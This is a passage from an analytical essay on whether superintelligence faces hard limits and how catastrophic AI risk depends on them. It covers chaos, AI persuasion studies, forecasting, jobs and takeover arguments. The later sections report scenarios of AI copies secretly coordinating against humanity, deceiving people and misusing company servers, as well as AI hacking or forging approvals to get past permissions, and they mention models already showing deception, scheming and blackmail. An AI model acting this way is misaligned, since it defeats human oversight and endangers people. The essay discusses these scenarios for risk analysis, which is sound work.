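days. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 20 days of forecast, because a thousand is about ten doublings. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement, so nobody can keep adding days forever.

Heninger (2023) uses the example of pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an initial uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of the disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the initial position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by just over four bounces.

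The weather may be even harder to predict, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose the error's last doubling before a forecast fails takes two days, the one before it one day, the one before that half a day, and so on. These times add up to four days, so no improvement in measurement could extend the forecast beyond that. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in conventional weather models, where the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

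AI weather models do not show the butterfly effect, yet they outperform the best conventional models on many measures. They learn from about 40 years of records, although an earlier estimate was that around 10³⁰ years would be needed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models do well because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The models learn how those motions usually affect large-scale weather, but avoid the rapid error growth that comes from simulating them. One AI model, Pangu-Weather, gives useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead when it moves forward a day at a time, but only 2.0 days ahead when it moves an hour at a time. An argument that a forecast is impossible may therefore apply only to one forecasting method.

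Nobody knows exactly how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for the starting conditions that would have given the AI model GraphCast its best forecasts of 2020. Small adjustments to the recorded conditions cut its ten-day error by 86%, and its forecasts kept some skill for 33 days, more than twice the conventional limit of two weeks. But the researchers could find these adjustments only because they knew the later weather. The same adjustments reduced another model's error by at most 21%, so many of them probably compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes.

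### Steering instead of predicting

Chaos limits how far ahead good pinball players can predict the ball's path, but it has little effect on their scores. They don't need to predict 12 bounces because they can catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings the ball back. Heninger takes this as a sign that skill helps only where the world is predictable. In the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reader quotes the writer Gwern's reply that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue.

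An agent that can keep correcting a system needs only short forecasts. If errors double every two days and the agent removes them every two days, they never grow to more than twice their initial size. Fusion researchers use fast but not very clever systems to control extremely hot, chaotic plasma in a similar way. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a pendulum that stays upright if its support vibrates quickly enough. Chaos can even help the agent, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

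Steering a chaotic system requires observing it and acting on it throughout. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties grew. A plan that nobody can correct after it starts still depends on prediction. However, a reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on LessWrong observes that an intelligent planner can often choose a different plan. For example, a city can build flood defences without knowing the date of the next flood.

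A superintelligence and a person might both do no better than historical averages at predicting the exact state of a chaotic system far in the future. People rarely need such predictions for their own sake, so this limit is a weak reason to think people would keep up with AI at the things they want to achieve.

### Ceilings and searches that explode

Some games limit the advantage that intelligence can bring. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no superintelligence could beat a perfect opponent, though it could still beat people who make mistakes. A large enough handicap can also outweigh greater skill. However well a system plays Go, it will lose to an average player who starts with enough extra stones.

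Other tasks are hard because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. A factory manager with 50 yes-or-no decisions has about a million billion combinations to choose from, and each further decision doubles the number. If the only method is to try every combination, a thousand times more computing power is enough for only ten more decisions.

| Task | Gain from a thousandfold improvement | Gain from a millionfold improvement |
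|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, if errors double every two days | 20 days | 40 days |
| Pinball, if errors grow fivefold at each bounce | 4.3 bounces | 8.6 bounces |
| Trying every combination of yes-or-no decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |

An intelligent system can avoid trying every possible solution if it finds a better method. For a large family of problems, called NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most computer scientists believe that it can't always find one quickly, but no one has proved this. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis proposed in 2026 suggest that experts overestimated how hard one of these problems is. But refuting the hypothesis would not by itself make large, hard cases quick to solve.

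Approximate answers are often good enough. A van with 20 stops can take about 60 million billion different routes, and finding the shortest may take a very long search. Yet a simple method from 1976 guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, and modern software usually does much better. Good approximations weaken the argument that hard problems would stop AI, but they also limit AI's advantage over people who have the same software. If a company's delivery routes are already within 2% of the shortest possible, a superintelligence can shorten them by at most 2%.

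An approximate guess at an encryption key is useless, because a key with one wrong digit does not unlock the message. Under the laws of physics, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A conventional computer that tried every 256-bit key, erasing one bit for each, would need more energy than a trillion Suns emit in their lifetimes. However, a quantum computer would need far fewer steps, and a clever attacker would instead look for a flaw in the software or trick someone into revealing the key.

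In most other respects, physical limits would allow thought far beyond the human level. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at the theoretical minimum energy per bit. Light needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth's surface, a delay that would slow down a mind spread across the planet but not one housed in a single building.

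### Persuading people

If human behaviour is chaotic, even a superintelligence might find people hard to manipulate. AI Impacts notes that chaos in groups of neurons typically makes their exact activity unpredictable within a second, so an AI system could not simulate someone's brain and test every possible argument on it. It could still learn which arguments usually work, as human persuaders do.

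*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and AI systems persuade others by text. Its four experiments, first reported in June 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

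The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves and averaged eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
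| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

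The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true.

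In the fourth experiment, people were asked to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that only humans are good at persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. They are weaker evidence about skills that depend on a face, a voice or years of trust, and the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk. But AI can be better than any human persuader and still have only limited power over people. Immediately after talking to the AI, about half of those who had opposed a policy still did not support it. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect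 on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Forecasting events

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that such events involve a lot of unavoidable chance and that human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

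Chance makes forecasting skill harder to see. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average score of 0.21, while someone who says 60% gets 0.22. But that small difference can be valuable. If a ticket costs 60 cents and pays $1 when the event happens, the perfect forecaster expects to make 10 cents on each one.

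AI has improved quickly at forecasting. On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won the tournament before. One company's system had also made a 6% return since June by betting $100,000 on a prediction market, though much of a return over such a short period could be luck.

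The tournament doesn't settle whether AI is better than the best people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes such wins as "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a separate series of Metaculus tournaments comparing AI systems with the best human forecasters, a team of professionals had so far beaten the AI team every time. AI also seems weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts thought AI was probably still worse than the best people at these. Such questions matter most for decisions because they concern what would follow from a choice.

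Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore looks doubtful but is not yet clearly wrong. A 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times also gives a reason to doubt that ordinary people were near the limit of forecasting accuracy. In that study, the best human forecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as others predicted events 60 days away.

### Roles that require a person

In some roles, being human is part of what people want. An AI system might weigh evidence better than any juror, but it could not serve on a jury where the law reserves that role for citizens. Spectators at a sprint want to see how fast a person can run, so a faster machine doesn't make the race pointless. If someone wants an apology from their brother, a better writer can't give it in his place.

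Other roles require someone who can bear the consequences of their actions. An official who misuses power can lose their job or go to prison, and DeBardeleben argues that present AI agents cannot be held accountable in this way. A laboratory that lets an agent run dangerous equipment is still responsible for what happens. The agent can improve the analysis behind a decision, but the authority to make that decision must still come from the institution.

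Laws and customs can change, so these roles are not permanent limits on AI. A person may also keep a role without doing much of its work. A judge who approved 200 AI-written decisions in an eight-hour day could spend an average of only 2.4 minutes on each. The judge would still be accountable, but the AI would effectively decide most cases.

These examples disprove the literal claim that artificial general intelligence would exceed humans in every context, because an AI cannot outperform people at being human. They do not show that people would stay ahead in any mental ability.

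### Why people might still have jobs

People could remain employed even if AI were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo explained this principle in 1817, when he showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The gains depend on how much of one good each country has to give up to produce another.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 20 reports or answer 4 calls, while a person can write 1 report or answer 2 calls. The AI is better at both, but each call takes it 15 minutes, in which it could write five reports. If the person answers two calls, the AI has time to write ten more reports, so the person is far more useful answering calls than writing one report.

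A person's pay for work that AI can do faster depends on how scarce AI is. Suppose an AI can write 20 reports or answer four calls in an hour, and a person can answer two calls. If reports sell for $5 each and there is too little computing power to meet demand, an hour of AI time is worth $100. The person saves half an hour of AI time by answering two calls, so a company would pay them up to $50 an hour. If anyone can rent the same AI for $2 an hour, the company would pay the person at most $1 an hour, because half an hour of AI time would cost only that much.

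Comparative advantage therefore gives people something useful to do but does not guarantee a wage they can live on. The falling cost of AI work would push wages down in jobs that AI can do. Demand for computing power could raise those wages again by keeping AI time expensive. Jobs that require a person would be safer, because cheaper AI would not replace the worker.

### Whether intelligence is near its optimum

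François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued in posts in March 2026 that intelligence cannot increase without limit. He sees it as a conversion ratio that measures how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, and any such ratio has a best possible value. Making a system more intelligent is then like "making the ball rounder", and each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. Chollet thinks smart people are close to the optimum but have not reached it. Machines will also have more speed and memory, but he argues that people can get most of these benefits from tools.

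Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where detailed prediction is impossible. They cite Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts discusses their argument and suggests another explanation, that leaders also need qualities such as charisma, and organisations may accept somewhat less intelligence to get them.

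The existence of an optimum doesn't show that people are close to it. As it evolved, the human brain had to use little energy and fit through the birth canal, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were nearly the best possible. People had centuries to approach perfect play in Go, but AlphaGo Zero overtook them after three days of practice. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if the world had few predictable patterns left to find, human science should also be about to stall, which few people expect.

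A more serious objection is that AI could outperform people even if they are near the optimum. In the persuasion experiments, the AI was no more persuasive than the best debaters when limited to human speed and length, much as Chollet might expect, but at its own speed it beat every group. Tools would not easily close that gap, because a person who used AI to write 300 words a second would have no time to read or choose them. Even if Chollet is right, people would be safe from being outperformed only at tasks that reward efficient learning and give little advantage to speed, memory or numbers.

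Researchers could test his narrower claim by giving people and AI systems the same few attempts at unfamiliar games. If he is right, AI's learning efficiency should level off a little above that of the best people, even as developers add more computing power.

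## How far catastrophic risk depends on the two claims

None of the main arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on AI exceeding humans in every context. An AI system that could shut down a country's power grid would be dangerous even if it couldn't look after a baby. Some arguments depend on innovation at an unprecedented rate, and some on AI being better than people at a few things, such as hacking or planning. Others depend only on large numbers of competent systems having access to money, computers or weapons.

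The table shows the least that each argument needs.

| Argument | Does it need unprecedentedly fast innovation? | Where must AI exceed people? |
|---|---|---|
| One project invents decisive weapons before anyone can respond | Yes | Research and strategy |
| AI seizes control of existing weapons or infrastructure | No | Hacking, persuasion or planning |
| AI defeats humanity and then runs the economy without people | Not necessarily | A few decisive areas |
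| A vast population of AI systems acts together against people | No | Nowhere, if there are enough of them |
| Terrorists use AI to make known kinds of weapon | No | Nowhere, since expert knowledge is enough |
| A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI | No | Nowhere |
| Smaller harms build up until society cannot recover | No | Nowhere |
| Hard decisions arrive faster than people can make them | Yes | Nowhere |

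Arguments that AI could take control also depend on it having a reason to try. Amodei rejects the view that advanced AI will inevitably seek power. But he says models have already shown deception, scheming and blackmail, so he treats the risk as real.

### Inventing a decisive weapon first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace summarises his argument that a project could gain such an advantage if AI improved quickly enough. In the historical cases he considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

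The value of a lead depends on the rate of innovation. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. At the ordinary pace, the leader's weapons are six months more advanced, which hardly matters. If technology advances ten times as fast, the leader's weapons are ahead by what would ordinarily be five years of progress. If it advances a hundred times as fast, they are ahead by fifty years of ordinary progress.

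Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 essay that AI would reach superintelligence within weeks or less once its self-improvement passed a critical point (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). If he and Soares are also right that a clever system could avoid most slow experiments, new weapons might follow soon afterwards.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the opposing view in Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought unlikely.

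The required gain shrinks as AI projects grow, so by the same reasoning a team with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain. One reader pointed out that a project might need to overpower only the world's armies, which are a small part of the world economy. Christiano accepted that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage.

Bostrom's argument therefore depends on more than the rate claim. It also requires one project to pull far ahead of the others and keep its methods to itself. If every country could rent the same AI and innovate ten times as fast, the rate of innovation would be unprecedented, but nobody would have a decisive lead.

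If that did happen, there might be little time to respond. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a fictional case in which a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones and causes human extinction. Most of its safeguards come before the first step in that case, such as halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

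### Being better at only a few things

Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, argues that AI could dominate the planet without being better than humans at every mental task. Humans came to dominate other animals even though chimpanzees have better short-term memory and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart. Similarly, people might remain as good as AI at recommending films and still lose control of the world's resources.

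Smith bets that today's AI could already defeat humanity if it had three more things:

- permanent autonomy and long-term memory;
- highly capable robots;
- a fully automated supply chain for producing AI.

He admits he might be wrong now but doubts he will still be wrong in three or four years. He suggests that people who don't want to hand over control should consider restricting at least one of the three.

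The argument depends mostly on these conditions. An automated supply chain would include mines, chip factories and power stations that run without people, much like the self-copying industry that Davidson and Hadshar forecast. Nobody has built anything close to it. Without it, an AI that defeated humanity would eventually run out of electricity and replacement chips. But this dependence protects people only from an AI that needs to survive. An attack could destroy both civilisation and the attacker's own computers, which would be a catastrophe even though nobody ended up in control.

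In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Grace questions the comparison with animals. She argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. She concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than any person should contribute somewhat more than a person does, but far less than a whole society. The Manhattan Project, for example, still took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

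She adds that intelligence is only one source of power. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Power also comes from money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, all of which people could deny to AI systems. The income from an AI's work would normally go to its owner. Employers might prefer a person with AI tools to an independent AI whose goals they could not check.

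The Spanish conquest of the Americas, which readers of Grace's earlier post discussed, is a partial counterexample. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred soldiers of their own. They had better weapons, but European diseases and many local people who wanted to overthrow their rulers also helped them. Outsiders who start with few allies can therefore recruit more, and AI has proved more persuasive than professional canvassers in text conversations. The example also supports Grace's point that intelligence alone did not decide the outcome.

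Grace's account of human success could favour AI. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating with one another. Her objections are therefore strong against a single clever system but much weaker against millions of copies that share what they learn. She says the outcome probably depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. Systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems that matched a million human civilisations probably could. She concludes that extinction or a similar disaster is a reasonable concern but sees no good case that it is overwhelmingly likely.

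An AI that is better than humans at only a few things might be able to cause a catastrophe without inventing anything. Luuk describes one route in which a dangerous system already exists and only a narrow set of permissions protects it. An AI that was good enough at hacking, or at deceiving the right official, could get past those permissions.

### Large numbers and wide access

Holden Karnofsky makes the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He imagines an AI system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person could do from a computer. This is a higher bar than the median human level that defines AGI, but it doesn't require superhuman ability. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on the estimates he uses, the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.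 That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

These copies could earn money to rent more computers, so their numbers would grow. Karnofsky asks what would happen if, for whatever reason, they coordinated against humanity. People could try to switch off the servers, so the copies would first need a safe place to operate. They might pay or deceive people into renting property for them, or keep using a company's servers while appearing to do its work. He thinks they could eventually build up enough weapons to overpower everyone else.

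Coordination is the weakest step in this argument. Grace notes that a technology can account for most of the world's capability without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different owners use it for different purposes. A million copies working for competing companies may obstruct one another as much as a million employees would. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between owners would not help if the AI systems shared goals that differed from everyone else's. Copies of one model might well share such goals, since they have the same training. Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, but points out that people in civil wars can start fighting quickly once they see a chance of success.

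In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems. These incidents suggest that AI agents can cause harm through their large numbers and wide access before either claim is true.

People could also cause a catastrophe with AI that follows instructions. Amodei is most worried about biology. Someone able to make a biological weapon now usually has years of training, a good career and a lot to lose. AI could give the same ability to a person who wants to kill many people but lacks the skill. It would only need to provide expert help with known methods, not make new discoveries.

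The evidence on how much AI helps is mixed. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the same period, found no clear benefit for novices in a laboratory, but it was too small to rule out a doubling. Amodei also concedes that few people who want to cause mass death would have the patience for months of work, though he thinks it unwise to rely on this.

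A government could misuse obedient AI on a larger scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems did those jobs as well as ordinary people and never disobeyed, a ruler would no longer depend on anyone's support.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a single decisive disaster with a slower route to catastrophe, in which smaller harms that each seem survivable build up until together they pass a critical threshold. The slower route requires neither fast innovation nor AI that is superior to humans. This argument is also harder to test than the others, because nobody knows where the threshold is.

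### Many hard decisions at once

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a danger that would remain even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. They forecast a century of progress in a decade, which would bring new weapons, new forms of surveillance and disputes over resources in space within a few years of one another. People would have to decide how to handle each one while the next was arriving.

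They illustrate this by imagining the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its speed. It would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

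Faster innovation is dangerous because some things, such as human thought, elections and treaty negotiations, would not speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, history would be the same but faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A president with a four-year term would face forty years' worth of new technology.

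Some problems can wait for better AI advisers, which could help solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse put nanotechnology mostly in this group. But other problems may arrive before AI can help, including attempts by people to seize power with AI. Some agreements are also possible only in advance. For example, the United States and China could each promise to share power if it reached superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one side had won, it would have no reason to make that promise.

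This worry depends on how quickly inventions are put to use. A thousand new theorems a day would not force a government to decide anything. If manufacturing and regulation delay most inventions, the difficult decisions will also come more slowly. New weapons might be an exception, because a government that feels threatened can pay to build them quickly, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

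### Whether bottlenecks make the world safer

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of people's reasons for disagreeing about AI risk, records an argument that physical limits protect society from a sudden AI takeover. Advanced AI needs enormous data centres that take years to build, so people would have time to notice the danger and respond. But Karnofsky argues that once a company has built the computers to train an AI system, it already has the computers to run a vast number of copies, which weakens this protection.

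Luuk makes a more detailed case with a simulation. An agent looks for useful ideas among many useless ones and has to test each idea it chooses. Intelligence is the probability that it picks the best idea available instead of choosing at random. Call this probability *a* for an AI and *h* for its human rivals. If a fraction *r* of the ideas would work, the AI finds useful ones faster by a factor of

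$$\frac{r+(1-r)\,a}{r+(1-r)\,h}$$

With *a* at 0.9 and *h* at 0.1, the AI is 4.8 times as fast if one idea in ten works. If almost none work, its advantage is close to ninefold, which is the upper limit.

Required approvals reduce this advantage. Suppose people need 90 days of testing to find something useful and the AI needs 10. If an authority then takes 30 days to approve each result, the totals are 120 and 40 days, and the AI's lead falls from ninefold to threefold. In Luuk's simulation of digital work, the lead falls similarly, from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

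These limits follow from the assumptions. In the simulation, intelligence cannot shorten or avoid tests, but Yudkowsky and Soares say a superintelligence would do so. The agent also waits for approval, whereas a hostile AI might forge it. Luuk counts a takeover as fast only if it takes between minutes and a couple of weeks, so slow experiments could rule out a fast takeover and still leave a danger that grows over several years. He accepts that the need for testing gives less protection in purely digital areas, where tests take almost no time.

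Slow adoption could hide the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that if AI improved rapidly inside laboratories but spread slowly, outsiders would see little of its progress until companies released it. A government that judged the risk by economic growth might then conclude that nothing important was happening.

Bottlenecks also slow defences, sometimes more than attacks. A company has to test a vaccine for safety, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, while an attacker has no reason to wait for a regulator. Amodei points out that a disease spreads by itself, but detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across huge numbers of people. Computer security has delays too, because a fix doesn't work until somebody installs it, but Amodei is more hopeful there. He thinks defenders could keep up with attackers if they invested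 enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, and they favour policies that make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, rather than drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence. Resilience is useful against most of the dangers in the table, including those that could arise even if both claims are false. It would protect poorly against a weapon that arrived before anyone had prepared for it, so the choice between resilience and restrictions depends partly on the rate claim.

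Some bottlenecks slow attackers much more than defenders, and governments can create them deliberately. Luuk recommends limiting AI agents' permissions, the damage they could cause and the secrets they can read. Amodei supports a law that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. He cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Such checks would take up little of legitimate researchers' time, and they would work against an attacker whether or not AI had sped up the rest of science.
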